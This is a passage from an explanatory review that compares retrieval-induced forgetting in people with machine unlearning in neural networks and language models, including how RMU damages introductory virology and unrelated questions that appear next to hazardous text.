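Storm and colleagues went further in 2006 by making practice impossible. They gave participants prompts such as "fruit–wo", which fits no fruit, so people searched without finding anything and no word grew stronger. Participants still forgot fruits they had studied. The average effect over eleven samples of this kind was 0.28, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.40, and none of three direct comparisons found more forgetting after possible practice than after impossible practice. This is a problem for the interference account, but less of one for the context account, because searching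 for a fruit could change a person's mental context whether or not the search succeeds.

Murayama and colleagues also found that, across 125 samples in which participants could recall words in any order, experiments with larger gains for practised words showed larger losses for related words. In 52 samples that controlled the order, this relationship disappeared. One extra unit of gain was associated with 0.02 units of extra forgetting (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.16). Telling participants the right answers during practice, which should strengthen the practised words further, did not increase the forgetting either.

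Raaijmakers replied with a computer simulation, which the Psychonomic Society's *Is iron stronger than copper?* describes. His model contained interference but no inhibition, and it reproduced the usual effect, with recall of 54% for unpractised relatives and 64% for baseline words. Over 10,000 simulated experiments, the correlation between the gain for practised words and the loss for their relatives was close to zero. Each word is scored only as recalled or not, which is too coarse to reveal the relationship built into the model. A missing correlation is therefore poor evidence against interference. The simulation doesn't explain the forgetting after impossible practice, where there was no gain.

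### People who should inhibit less

Many supporters of the inhibition account regard inhibition as a form of mental control, like ignoring a distraction. If so, people with weaker control, such as older adults and children, should show less forgetting. In the meta-analysis, the average forgetting effect was 0.42 for older adults and 0.47 for the younger adults tested alongside them. It was 0.56 for children and 0.64 for their adult comparison groups. Neither difference was statistically significant.

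The patients in the analysis had conditions thought to impair control, such as schizophrenia or frontal lobe damage. They showed no forgetting in the five samples where the order of recall was controlled (−0.03), but the healthy comparison groups in those studies showed no reliable forgetting either (0.22, with an interval that included zero).

Defenders answer that the samples were too healthy or too mature. Aslan and Bäuml found no retrieval-induced forgetting in kindergarten children or in adults over 75. Román and colleagues weakened control directly by giving young adults a second task during practice. Recall of the practised words improved as much as usual, but recall of related words did not fall. This experiment is more persuasive than the comparisons between groups because it changed only one thing, and the interference account does not obviously predict the result.

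### Changing the mental context

Jonker and colleagues designed experiments in which the inhibition and context accounts make opposite predictions. In the simplest, 30 students reread some of the pairs, which, as usual, did not impair their memory of the others. A second group reread the pairs after spending a minute imagining their parents' house and sketching its layout, which was meant to change their mental context. A third group did the same but answered questions about the original study session just before the test.

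In the last experiment, 164 students practised recall in the ordinary way while short videos of everyday scenes played alongside the words. One set of videos played during the study session and a different set played during the practice session. During the test, half the students saw the practice videos for the practised categories and the other half saw the study videos.

| What participants did | Inhibition account | Context account | Result |
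|---|---|---|---|
| Reread some pairs | No forgetting | No forgetting | No forgetting |
| Imagined a house, then reread some pairs | No forgetting | Forgetting | Forgetting |
| The same, then thought back to the study session | No forgetting | No forgetting | No forgetting |
| Practised recall, saw the practice videos at the test | Forgetting | Forgetting | Forgetting |
| Practised recall, saw the study videos at the test | Forgetting | No forgetting | No forgetting |

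The context account predicted all five correctly. Jonker and colleagues repeated the house experiment with new students and found the same pattern. After rereading with a change of context, students recalled 54% of unpractised related words and 63% of baseline words. Those who thought back to the study session recalled 56% and 57%, respectively.

Buchli, Storm and Bjork (2016), in *Explaining retrieval-induced forgetting*, tried to reproduce the forgetting after rereading. In each of the first two of their three experiments, they divided 240 students among four groups, each about twice the size of the original study's groups. Between studying and rereading, some students described a holiday, either in the United States or abroad, and others described a home, either their own or their parents'. The more distant scenes should have changed the context more and so caused more forgetting. None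 of these groups showed significant forgetting, including the one that described their parents' home, whose procedure closely matched the original.

This casts serious doubt on the claim that a change of context is enough to cause forgetting. It doesn't undermine the video experiment, in which restoring the study context removed the forgetting that ordinary practice causes. But Murayama and colleagues also point to experiments in which people practise by producing category members that were not on the study list. At the test, people know that every word they need comes from the study session, so they have little reason to search their memory of the practice session. The average forgetting effect was still 0.29. Context may well contribute to retrieval-induced forgetting, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

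### Several mechanisms at once

Recent work has moved away from choosing one mechanism. *Separating Inhibition and Interference in Retrieval-Induced Forgetting*, a 2021 doctoral thesis by Kovacs, argues that lists of categories allow inhibition and interference to act together. Kovacs instead used pairs of unrelated words, so that the two could be varied separately, and found signs of both. Only the effect attributed to inhibition depended on sleep and on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in mental control. Kovacs concludes that inhibition causes most of the forgetting but cannot explain every demonstration of it.

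Bäuml and Kliegl take a similar position in their 2025 review, that inhibition acts during practice and blocking during the test. They mention the context account of forgetting only in passing. The meta-analysis supports them in that most of its results favour inhibition, with the reversed task and the comparisons between age groups as the main exceptions. But nobody has established how much each mechanism contributes. Comparing the average for new cues with the yardstick can't establish this, because the tests may differ in sensitivity.

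### What better cues would bring back

The accounts imply different things about collateral loss. If rival memories block an intact memory, the loss depends on the cue, and a cue that avoids the rivals should bring the memory back. If people are searching the wrong context, a reminder of the right one should do the same. If the memory itself is weaker, recall should be impaired with every cue. A very good cue might still bring it to mind, but the same cue would also help memories that practice never harmed. The informative measure is therefore whether the gap in recall between harmed and unharmed memories closes, since recall could improve even if the memory is weaker.

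In an earlier study, *Less we forget* (2012), Jonker, Seli and MacLeod found that forgetting disappeared when they changed the test cue. Participants studied birds of prey and pet birds without being told about this division, then practised recalling only one kind. They showed forgetting for the other kind when the cue was "bird", but not when the cue specified the kind. A cue such as "bird of prey" is better as well as new, because it excludes all the practised pets. Recovery is not usually this complete, since some forgetting remained, on average, in the 67 samples with new cues.

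The same distinction applies to a language model that answers fewer virology questions after unlearning. If the adjacent knowledge is intact and only one phrasing of a question fails to retrieve it, the public-health student might get an answer by rephrasing, and a score from a single exam would overstate the damage. If the knowledge itself is weaker, rephrasing won't restore it. The experiments on people can't establish which of these happens in a model, because unlearning changes the model's weights directly and doesn't involve a person trying to recall a word.

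## Why overlapping storage makes neighbours vulnerable in neural networks

In a neural network, each association, such as the one between a question and its answer, depends on many weights, and each weight contributes to many associations. Researchers call this distributed storage. When a developer changes weights to remove one association, the others that depend on those weights change too, so unlearning can damage harmless knowledge.

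The same overlap also makes a network useful. *Perspectives in Memory Research* notes that the earliest network models of memory could generalise to new inputs that resembled stored ones, but that their stored items interfered with one another, especially when related. A language model trained on little text about a particular virus may still tell the public-health student how it probably spreads, because the answer depends on weights adjusted during training on texts about other viruses.

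### Catastrophic interference

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition sums that include a one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. Accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by 15. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which people learned pairs such as "dax–regal" and then learned new adjectives for the same nonsense syllables. They forgot the first adjectives only gradually.

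Researchers already knew that new learning disrupted old learning in these networks, but McCloskey and Cohen complained that people had described the damage as mild or easy to avoid. They suggested that the damage came from the single set of shared weights, which also allowed the networks to generalise. The problem is not limited to the small networks of the 1980s. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as tending to forget catastrophically when they train on something new.

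A network that scored zero on old material sometimes still retained some of what it had learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn material it had apparently forgotten, and found that relearning was often very quick. Later work found other cases in which more of the learning had been lost. The retraining test that exposed leftover biology knowledge in a model unlearned with RMU uses the same logic.

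One remedy was rehearsal, or mixing some of the old items in with the new ones during training. According to French, every version researchers tried reduced the forgetting. The retain set has the same role in unlearning. However, rehearsal directly protects only what the developer rehearses. In 1995 Robins found a substitute for old items that were no longer available. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs and rehearsed those input-output pairs. This reduced forgetting, though less than rehearsing the real items did.

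Other researchers reduced the overlap itself, for instance by letting only a few units respond to each item. This also reduced forgetting, but the networks became worse at generalising to new items and at telling items apart. Storing everything separately would therefore serve the student poorly, because the student may ask a question the model has never seen.

The addition experiment may exaggerate the danger for language models. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared in highly structured subjects if the network had first trained on a random sample of the subject, because new items then resembled what it had already learned. McClelland similarly associates catastrophic interference with rapid learning of information that conflicts with prior knowledge. Language models have trained on an enormous sample of highly structured text, so learning one more consistent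 fact should cause fairly little interference. But unlearning trains a model, often in a short burst, to respond in ways that conflict with what it has learned, and interference is worst under those conditions.

### A worked example

A very simple network shows how the damage spreads. It has two input units connected directly to one output unit. An input pattern $x$ is a pair of numbers, the weights $w$ are another pair, and the network's answer is their dot product, $w \cdot x$: multiply the corresponding numbers and add the results. *Learning in PDP Models*, a handbook chapter on networks of this kind, derives what happens when training on one pattern changes the weights. If the patterns have length 1 and the step changes the answer to $x_1$ by an amount $e$, the answer to another pattern $x_2$ changes by

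$$\Delta y_2 = e\,(x_1 \cdot x_2).$$

The dot product of the two patterns measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Let $x_1 = (1, 0)$ stand for a hazardous fact and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ for a harmless neighbour. Both have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. With the weights $(1, 0.5)$, the network gives the correct answer, 1, to each. Subtracting the first association, $(1, 0)$, leaves the weights $(0, 0.5)$. The answer to $x_1$ falls to 0, as intended, but the answer to $x_2$ also falls, to 0.4. That drop is 0.6 times the drop for $x_1$ because the overlap is 0.6. If the neighbour had been $(0, 1)$, with no overlap, its answer would not have changed.

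The overlap helps during learning. If a network starts with all its weights at zero, training it to output 1 for $x_1$ also raises its output for $x_2$ to 0.6. Removing the answer to $x_1$ reverses this gain.

In this case the damage is avoidable. Subtracting $(1, -0.75)$ instead leaves the weights $(0, 1.25)$, which give 0 for $x_1$ and exactly 1 for $x_2$. This change to the weights is 1.25 times the size of the simple one. With an overlap of 0.99, it would be about seven times the size. In a bigger network, a larger change can do more harm to other patterns that it wasn't designed to preserve.

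Sometimes no such change exists. The chapter gives the standard condition, called linear independence: a network of this kind can learn an arbitrary new answer to one pattern without ruining the others only if that pattern is not a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the developer also wants to keep the answer to $x_3 = (0, 1)$, which is 0.5 under the original weights. The hazardous pattern is now a combination of the two harmless ones,

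$$x_1 = \tfrac{5}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{4}{3}x_3,$$

so its answer must be $\tfrac{5}{3}(1) - \tfrac{4}{3}(0.5) = 1$. Any weights that preserve both harmless answers preserve the hazardous one too. High-school chemistry, the example that Bogen and colleagues give, poses the same problem.

This is an illustration and not a procedure for language models, which have many layers and don't simply add up their inputs. But part of the mathematics does carry over. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, studied knowledge editing, in which a developer changes a model's answer on a single fact. The leading methods treat one part of a layer as a linear memory. It receives a pattern of activations $k$, called a key, and returns the stored information. Hu and colleagues showed that when an edit changes what the layer returns for one key, the output for another key shifts by a fraction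 $p$ of that change, where

$$p = \frac{u \cdot v}{u \cdot u}.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the edited key and the other key, adjusted for how the stored keys vary together. Without that adjustment, and with keys of length 1, $p$ is the dot product from the example. The editing methods make the change that disturbs the other stored facts least in total, but some disturbance remains whenever $p$ is not zero.

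Hu and colleagues then calculated $p$ for pairs of facts in six families of language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3. They found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were very close to zero, but a few were much larger. Bigger models had less overlap. They attribute the overlap to limited capacity, since the models represent more features than they have separate directions for. Small shifts also accumulate, and standard editing methods can make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits. Removing a whole subject is presumably more like a long series of edits than a single edit.

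These measurements explain how an edit can affect a fact nobody meant to change, but they don't establish that virology and introductory biology overlap heavily. Researchers have tested the effect of overlap more directly in controlled experiments on entanglement, by training models in which two subjects share more or less of their storage and comparing the damage.

### Network models of retrieval-induced forgetting

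Psychologists have also used neural networks to explain why recalling "orange" makes people forget "banana". The inhibition account needs a mechanism for finding the right memory to weaken. *A Neural Network Model of Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* (Norman, Newman and Detre, 2007) describes one built from simple changes to connections.

In this model, each word is a set of interconnected units, and inhibition keeps only the units with the strongest input on. When the network practises "orange", inhibition first settles at a level where the units for "orange" are on and all others are off. Inhibition then rises, which switches off the most weakly supported units for "orange", and the learning rule strengthens their connections to the rest of the word. Next, inhibition falls below its normal level, which switches on the units for "banana" that had narrowly missed the threshold. The rule weakens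 their connections to the other active units, including one another.

Both adjustments come from the same equation,

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\,(X_i^{+}Y_j^{+} - X_i^{-}Y_j^{-}),$$

where $X_i$ and $Y_j$ are the activities of two connected units and $\varepsilon$ sets the speed of learning. The plus signs mark the more correct state of the network and the minus signs the less correct one. A connection grows stronger if its two units are active together mainly in the more correct state, and weaker if they are active together mainly in the other.

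This mechanism accounts for several findings in people. An obscure fruit such as "guava" gets too little input to switch on when inhibition falls, so it keeps its connections. Rereading "fruit–orange" supports "orange" so strongly that its rivals seldom come close to the threshold. The units for "banana" lose connections to one another, which makes the word harder to recall from any cue, including a new one such as "monkey". Norman and colleagues also predicted that rereading would cause forgetting if the two memories overlapped heavily. They listed, among the challenges for their model, evidence that similarity and links between memories can protect against forgetting.

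In 2019, Ritvo, Turk-Browne and Norman made a proposal that partly meets that challenge. They argued that a competing memory changes according to how active it becomes. If it stays inactive, it doesn't change. Moderate activity weakens its connections, and strong activity strengthens them. Ritvo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) implemented this idea in *A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories*. In their model, a moderately active competitor loses its connections to the units it shares with the practised memory, so the two memories overlap less. When the competitor is strongly active, those connections strengthen and the memories overlap more.

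One experiment that Ritvo and colleagues simulated used pairs of objects that were identical except for colour. Participants learned to associate each object with a different face and later picked its colour from a continuous wheel. When the two colours were 48 degrees apart, people remembered them accurately. At 24 degrees, they remembered the colours as further apart than they were, and at 6 degrees this distortion disappeared. The network reproduced this pattern as the researchers increased the number of units the two objects shared. If the same holds for words and facts, moderately related memories would be the most vulnerable, while closely related ones would come to mind strongly enough to benefit.

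A rule that allows a competing memory to be unchanged, harmed or helped could explain almost any result unless researchers measure that memory's activity separately, which brain imaging lets them do. *Retrieval practice facilitates memory updating by enhancing and differentiating medial prefrontal cortex representations* compared how strongly competing memories reappeared during practice with how strongly they reappeared at the final test. The relationship had the predicted U shape in the ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising what people see. This evidence is encouraging but not decisive. *Correcting the hebbian mistake* points out that a model that learns by correcting its own errors has the same U-shaped function, so the two theories are hard to tell apart by their predictions.

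*An associative learning account for retrieval-induced forgetting* (Hiatt and Jones, 2020) explains the forgetting without inhibition in the usual sense. In its model, the link between two concepts strengthens when a person thinks of them together and weakens when the person thinks of one without the other. Practising "fruit–orange" brings "fruit" to mind without "banana", so the link from "fruit" to "banana" weakens. The memory of "banana" itself is no weaker than that of a baseline word.

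Hiatt and Jones tested the model on a 2004 experiment by Perfect and colleagues, in which 90 people learned 24 words, each with a category and a photograph of a face. After practising some of the words with their categories, people showed the usual forgetting when the category was the cue and hardly any when the face was. The model's averages closely matched those of the participants ($R^2 = 0.94$), but this was only one experiment, and Hiatt and Jones had changed two of the model's settings from their defaults and chosen a third. They also concede that the model has "some dynamics that can be construed as inhibitory", since practice does weaken something in it. Raaijmakers's simulation, which the Psychonomic Society describes, is a purer alternative to inhibition because practice weakens nothing in it.

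The face experiment favours Hiatt and Jones. But a model in which only the link from the category weakens doesn't obviously predict forgetting with new cues, which Murayama and colleagues found on average. Norman and colleagues can explain this finding more easily, though they too had to account for why some new cues reveal forgetting and others don't.

### How far the comparison with people holds

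Retrieval-induced forgetting has no direct equivalent in the everyday use of a language model. Recalling something changes a person's memory, but a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it answers, so a thousand questions about influenza will not make it worse at answering questions about measles. Earlier text in a conversation can affect later answers, but only while that text remains in the prompt.

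Unlearning does change the weights, but the developer imposes that change. In the experiments on people, "banana" becomes harder to recall because it competes with a memory that someone is trying to retrieve. Removing knowledge from a network can damage a harmless fact merely because the two share weights, even if they would never compete as answers. The finding that obscure words are safer than familiar ones may not apply to networks, because it seems to depend on which words come to mind. The think/no-think task is a closer parallel, since people in it deliberately target the unwanted memory.

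The protective effect of links may not carry over to unlearning either. An association with "orange" can help someone recall "banana" partly because the memory of "orange" is still there, and stronger than before. Unlearning tries to remove the linked knowledge. If a model relies on specialist virology to answer some introductory questions, close links between the two could increase the damage to its introductory knowledge.

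The question of whether a human memory is blocked or weakened has a counterpart in neural networks. Blocking resembles suppression, and weakening is a step towards removal, though much of the memory may remain. Researchers can test both people and models by changing the cue or by measuring how quickly they relearn, a method Ebbinghaus proposed for human memory in 1885. These parallels help researchers design tests, but researchers can't use them to predict how much adjacent knowledge a particular unlearning method will damage.

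### Tests on language models

Nobody seems to have published a test of the standard retrieval-practice procedure on a language model. The nearest experiment concerns a different kind of forgetting, in which people remember an object less well after correctly denying a false description of it than after confirming a true one. Capuano, Boschert and Kaup (2025), in *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, adapted the human experiment for three models, all now superseded. The effect appeared in ChatGPT-3.5, only marginally in GPT-4o mini, and not at all in Llama-3-70B. These mixed results don't support a general claim that language models forget as people do.

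Other researchers have studied competition between items in the prompt. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) distinguishes this from catastrophic forgetting, which happens when training changes the weights. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read a series of updates to the same items and had to report the latest values. Telling them to forget the earlier values improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points after 100 updates. Models also tended to pick values from just before the instruction, so the instruction changed which wrong values they gave but didn't prevent most errors. This is a kind of blocking, since the right value is still in the prompt, but the experiment didn't measure damage to stored knowledge.

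For that, researchers have to change the weights. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small language model on an artificial world of 2,048 numbered entities. The entities formed three rings, each with its own order, and every fact stated which entity lay one to four steps from another in a given direction. After training, the model's activations for the entities also formed rings. The model could use this structure to infer facts missing from its training data.

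Nishi and colleagues then edited individual facts with a standard method. They assigned one ring to the edits and another to the facts the method was supposed to protect. The third ring was in neither group, like the harmless biology that falls outside both the forget set and the retain set. An edit that changed one entity's neighbour also distorted the activations for other entities, sometimes destroying the ring completely. The model became worse at recalling facts and inferring new ones. Edits that moved an entity further from its original place caused more distortion.

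Editing facts about the days of the week caused similar distortion in pre-trained Llama and Mamba models, which also represent the days as a ring. Preliminary results were similar for countries and their cities, which form a tree. Because these edits replaced a true fact with one that contradicted its neighbours, they may do more damage than an unlearning method that supplies no false answer. But they show how a change aimed at one fact can damage the structure a model uses to represent related ones.

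## What unlearning did to virology and to harmless questions near it

Researchers often compare new unlearning methods with RMU, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. RMU barely changed a model's average exam score, but it removed nearly all the introductory virology knowledge the model could show on a test.

### How RMU works

A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes new activations from those of the layer before it. RMU trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, hazardous text produces meaningless activations and ordinary text produces the same activations as before training. The later layers therefore receive no useful input when the text is hazardous.

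The training reduces the sum of two quantities. Let $h_{\text{new}}(t)$ be the activations, a list of several thousand numbers, that the model in training computes for token $t$ at the chosen layer. The developer picks a random direction $r$ once, at the start, and a number $c$ that sets how far to push the activations in that direction. For a hazardous text of $N$ tokens, the forget term is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,r\rVert^2 .$$

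The double bars denote length, so each term in the sum is the squared distance from a token's activations to the target $c\,r$. As training reduces this distance, the activations for all hazardous text move toward one arbitrary point, and the differences between them, which carried the information, shrink.

For an ordinary text, the retain term is

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2 ,$$

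where $h_{\text{old}}(t)$ comes from an untouched copy of the model. This term is zero as long as ordinary text produces exactly the activations it always did, and it grows as they drift. Training minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. A larger $\alpha$ protects ordinary text more strongly and allows less forgetting, so it is one of the settings that move RMU along its trade-off curve.

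Neither formula refers to facts or danger. RMU adjusts the weights in only three layers, and those weights come to respond to whatever distinguishes the hazardous papers from the ordinary text. One obvious difference is that many of the papers are about viruses. The public-health student's question about how a virus spreads is on the same subject, so its activations are likely to move towards the random point too.

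In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues called the method CUT and chose the direction differently. They told the model it was a novice in a topic such as bioterrorism, then told it that it was an expert, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They argued that pushing along this "novice" direction was more precise than pushing along a generic one. The final version uses a random direction.

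### The fall in virology scores

Both versions report results for Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights. Its scores before unlearning differ slightly between the versions, so each score after unlearning is comparable only with the score before unlearning from the same version.

| Zephyr-7B, % correct | Before CUT | After CUT | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 63.7 | 31.2 |
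| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 68.1 | 63.2 |

Only points above the 25% expected from guessing can reflect knowledge. Zephyr had 38.7 such points on WMDP biology before RMU and 6.2 after, a loss of 84%. On virology it had 27.4 before and 0.9 after, a loss of 97%. By this measure, RMU removed a larger share of the introductory virology than of the knowledge it was meant to remove. The comparison is slightly biased against RMU, because some of the WMDP points above 25% reflect test-taking tricks rather than knowledge.

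Errors in the virology test limit even a knowledgeable model to about 60%. GPT-4, which Li and colleagues tested for comparison, scored 93.9% on college biology but 58.2% on virology. Zephyr's original 52.4% was therefore fairly close to the highest score anyone could expect, and unlearning reduced it to the level of guessing.

Accuracy fell much less in college biology than in virology, the subject closest to the forget set. The college biology score dropped 4.9 points after RMU, or seven of the test's 144 questions, and chance could account for some of that.

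Li and colleagues also applied CUT to Yi-34B, a larger and more knowledgeable model. Its virology score fell from 56.6% to 27.7% and its college biology score from 88.2% to 81.9%. Because they unlearned hazardous cybersecurity at the same time, its computer security score also fell, from 84% to 46%, a larger drop than Zephyr's, from 63% to 50%. They judged that the method "unlearns too much" in both computer security and introductory virology.

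Li and colleagues also tried three older unlearning methods on Zephyr, which worked worse than CUT. Each lowered the virology score by 11 or 12 points, but none brought the WMDP biology score below 43%. All three also did far more damage elsewhere, leaving overall MMLU scores between 41.5% and 51.9%. CUT harmed virology more than they did because it was the only one of the four that made the model forget much.

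### The choice of text to protect

For these results, Li and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles on many subjects, as the retain set instead of their general biology papers. They did so because they found that the method worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set. Texts that resemble the forget set could reteach the model what it was supposed to forget.

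The two formulas conflict because a harmless paper on a virus shares much of its vocabulary with a hazardous one. If the harmless paper is in the retain set, training tries to keep the activations for those words in place and push them away at the same time. Using Wikipedia articles as the retain set instead mostly removes the conflict and makes forgetting easier, but it gives training very little information about where hazardous biology ends and introductory virology begins. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and released their biology papers in the hope that later methods would make better use of them. Some of the damage to virology may therefore result from a decision that favoured forgetting rather than from a limit on what unlearning can do.

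Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because doing so might have reduced the models' general ability, but the chemistry scores still fell slightly. After the researchers used CUT to remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge, Zephyr's score on the WMDP chemistry questions fell from 44.2% to 40.5%, and Yi's fell from 54.4% to 50.2%.

Li and colleagues also used CUT to remove three ordinary academic subjects from Zephyr, with textbooks as the forget sets. For each, they tested the model on a related subject that they wanted it to keep.

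| Subject removed | Its score, before and after | Related subject to keep | Its score, before and after | All of MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |

Zephyr lost 84% of its points above guessing in jurisprudence (the theory of law), 43% in econometrics and 11% in mathematics. We would expect this order if damage spreads through shared storage, since jurisprudence is practically part of law, while mathematics has many uses outside physics. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody measured how much storage the subjects shared, and Zephyr was so weak at mathematics that it had fewer than ten points to lose.

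### Harmless questions in a hazardous context

Exams present questions one at a time, so they also don't measure what happens when harmless and hazardous material appear together. The student might paste in a news story about a laboratory leak and then ask what a virus is made of. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle such mixtures. In their hardest test, they put a WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. The two questions could be unrelated, such as one about the history of biological attacks followed by one on abstract algebra.

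After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr scored 56.4% on MMLU, but only 29.4%, slightly better than guessing, when a WMDP question preceded each item. Because extra text might distract any model, the original Zephyr serves as a control. Its score fell from 58.1% to 55.9% when the WMDP questions were added. Distraction can therefore account for about 2 points of the 27-point fall, and the rest must come from unlearning.

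Smaller hints of the hazardous subject did less harm. In a second test, Ling and colleagues replaced one wrong answer with a term from the hazardous material. For instance, a wrong answer to a question about keloids, a kind of scar, became "SARS-CoV-2". The untouched model scored 61.1% on these altered questions, slightly above its normal score, presumably because the new answers were easy to rule out. The RMU models showed no such gain, averaging 52.6% over ten training runs.

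In a third test, a one-line label above an unrelated question described the context as "biosecurity risk". The RMU models averaged 50.2% with this label, and the untouched model scored 53.1%. That gap is not much larger than the usual variation between RMU runs. A passing mention of biosecurity apparently does little harm, although a full paragraph of hazardous material can disable the model for whatever follows.

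Ling and colleagues also printed some of the models' written answers. The RMU model correctly answered chlorophyll when asked which pigment makes plants green. When the researchers prefaced the question with a statement that the prompt was part of a biosecurity review and that nobody wanted operational instructions, the model produced "This is a saaaa". They put a similar preface before a question about which blood cells carry oxygen. The untouched model answered red blood cells, while the RMU model began a sentence about a group of people involved in accidents in 2019.

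The RMU model had not lost the fact about chlorophyll, because it answered correctly when the preface was missing. Psychologists who study human memory would call the fact blocked rather than weakened, since a better cue brought it back. RMU's design probably explains the failure. Words such as "biosecurity" and "pathogen" push the activations towards the random point, and the disruption carries over to the harmless question because a model interprets each part of a prompt in light of what came before.

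The same thing may have happened to some of the introductory virology that RMU seemed to remove. A virology question itself contains hazardous-sounding words, so the student can't avoid the trigger by leaving out a preface. A score of 25.9% is consistent with the knowledge being gone, but also with the model still having it and being unable to use it on text about viruses. Researchers have often recovered knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned, which suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

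### BLUR and the need for a control

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) had already built BLUR, a benchmark for mixtures of this kind. They observe that some questions don't clearly belong to either the forget set or the retain set, such as whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon, so it isn't clear how a model that has unlearned bioweapons should respond.

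The benchmark itself uses simpler mixtures. For WMDP, it joins each hazardous question to one of 713 harmless questions, written for the benchmark, on seven college subjects from astronomy to sociology. The score measures how much of the untouched model's answer to the harmless question reappears, word for word and in the same order, in the unlearned model's reply. A score of 1 means all of it reappears.

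After gradient ascent, the model reproduced 0.234 of the original answer when it got the harmless question alone, but only 0.056 when it also got a hazardous one. In one example, Hu and colleagues asked a model for Euler's theorem in number theory. It gave a recognisable answer with some nonsense symbols, but when they added a hazardous question, its answer left out the theorem entirely. They concluded that popular unlearning methods perform poorly when a query mixes harmless and hazardous material.

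However, they didn't report how the untouched model scored on the joined questions. Ling and colleagues reported that score, which was only 0.238 because a reply to two questions has less room for each. With this control, we can calculate what share of the untouched model's performance each method kept.

| Method | Harmless question alone | Share of untouched model | Both questions together | Share of untouched model |
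|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 1.000 | 100% | 0.238 | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.234 | 23% | 0.056 | 24% |
| NPO | 0.188 | 19% | 0.057 | 24% |
| SCRUB | 0.334 | 33% | 0.104 | 44% |
| RMU | 0.563 | 56% | 0.129 | 54% |

NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) trains a model to treat hazardous text as an answer to avoid. SCRUB trains it to differ from the original model on the forget set and match it on the retain set. For all four methods, the share kept is about the same or higher when harmless and hazardous questions are asked together. On this test, the unlearned models were already answering harmless questions poorly, and adding hazardous ones made little further difference. Counting matching words is a crude way to grade an answer, as Hu and colleagues point out, so the table doesn't rule out some extra harm. But the evidence for such harm comes mainly from the multiple-choice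 results, where combining the questions hardly affected the original model.

BLUR also includes a multiple-choice test, in which Hu and colleagues replaced wrong MMLU answers with terms from the forget set, much as Ling and colleagues did later. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB did well, and some scores even rose slightly, but RMU's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the other methods make the hazardous terms less probable in any context, which helps the model reject them as answers. RMU has no such effect, and the terms disrupt the model's handling of the whole question. The weakness is therefore specific to one way of unlearning.

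### Harmful and harmless uses of one idea

The harmless questions in the tests above are usually unrelated to the hazard, but the student's difficulty is that one subject has both harmful and harmless uses. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, with 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts such as cybersecurity, disinformation and chemical synthesis. In each pair, one text shows a harmful use of the concept and the other shows a benign use.

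Kale and Harris first trained models on all the texts, so that they knew exactly what there was to forget. They then had each model unlearn the harmful texts, with the benign ones as the retain set. For comparison, they trained a model on the benign texts only, which shows roughly what perfect removal would achieve. They trained another to refuse the harmful requests. A separate language model graded the replies for harmfulness on harmful requests and for helpfulness on benign ones. The difference between these two grades is the separation score. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

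| | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Refusal training | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Benign texts only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

RMU did best among the four unlearning methods but reached only half the separation of the model that was never trained on the harmful texts. Of its 0.31 shortfall, 0.15 came from lost helpfulness and 0.16 from remaining harmfulness. Gradient ascent suppressed the harmful replies much better, but it also suppressed most of the helpful ones. Refusal training achieved better separation than RMU, although it leaves the harmful knowledge in the model.

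RMU did little damage to benign uses here compared with the virology results, lowering helpfulness by only 0.07 from its level before unlearning. There are two possible reasons, which can't be separated in this experiment. One is that the retain set contained a benign counterpart for every harmful text, whereas Li and colleagues protected biology with general Wikipedia articles. The other is that the models had learned the harmful texts recently and separately, which may make them easier to remove than knowledge from the original training.

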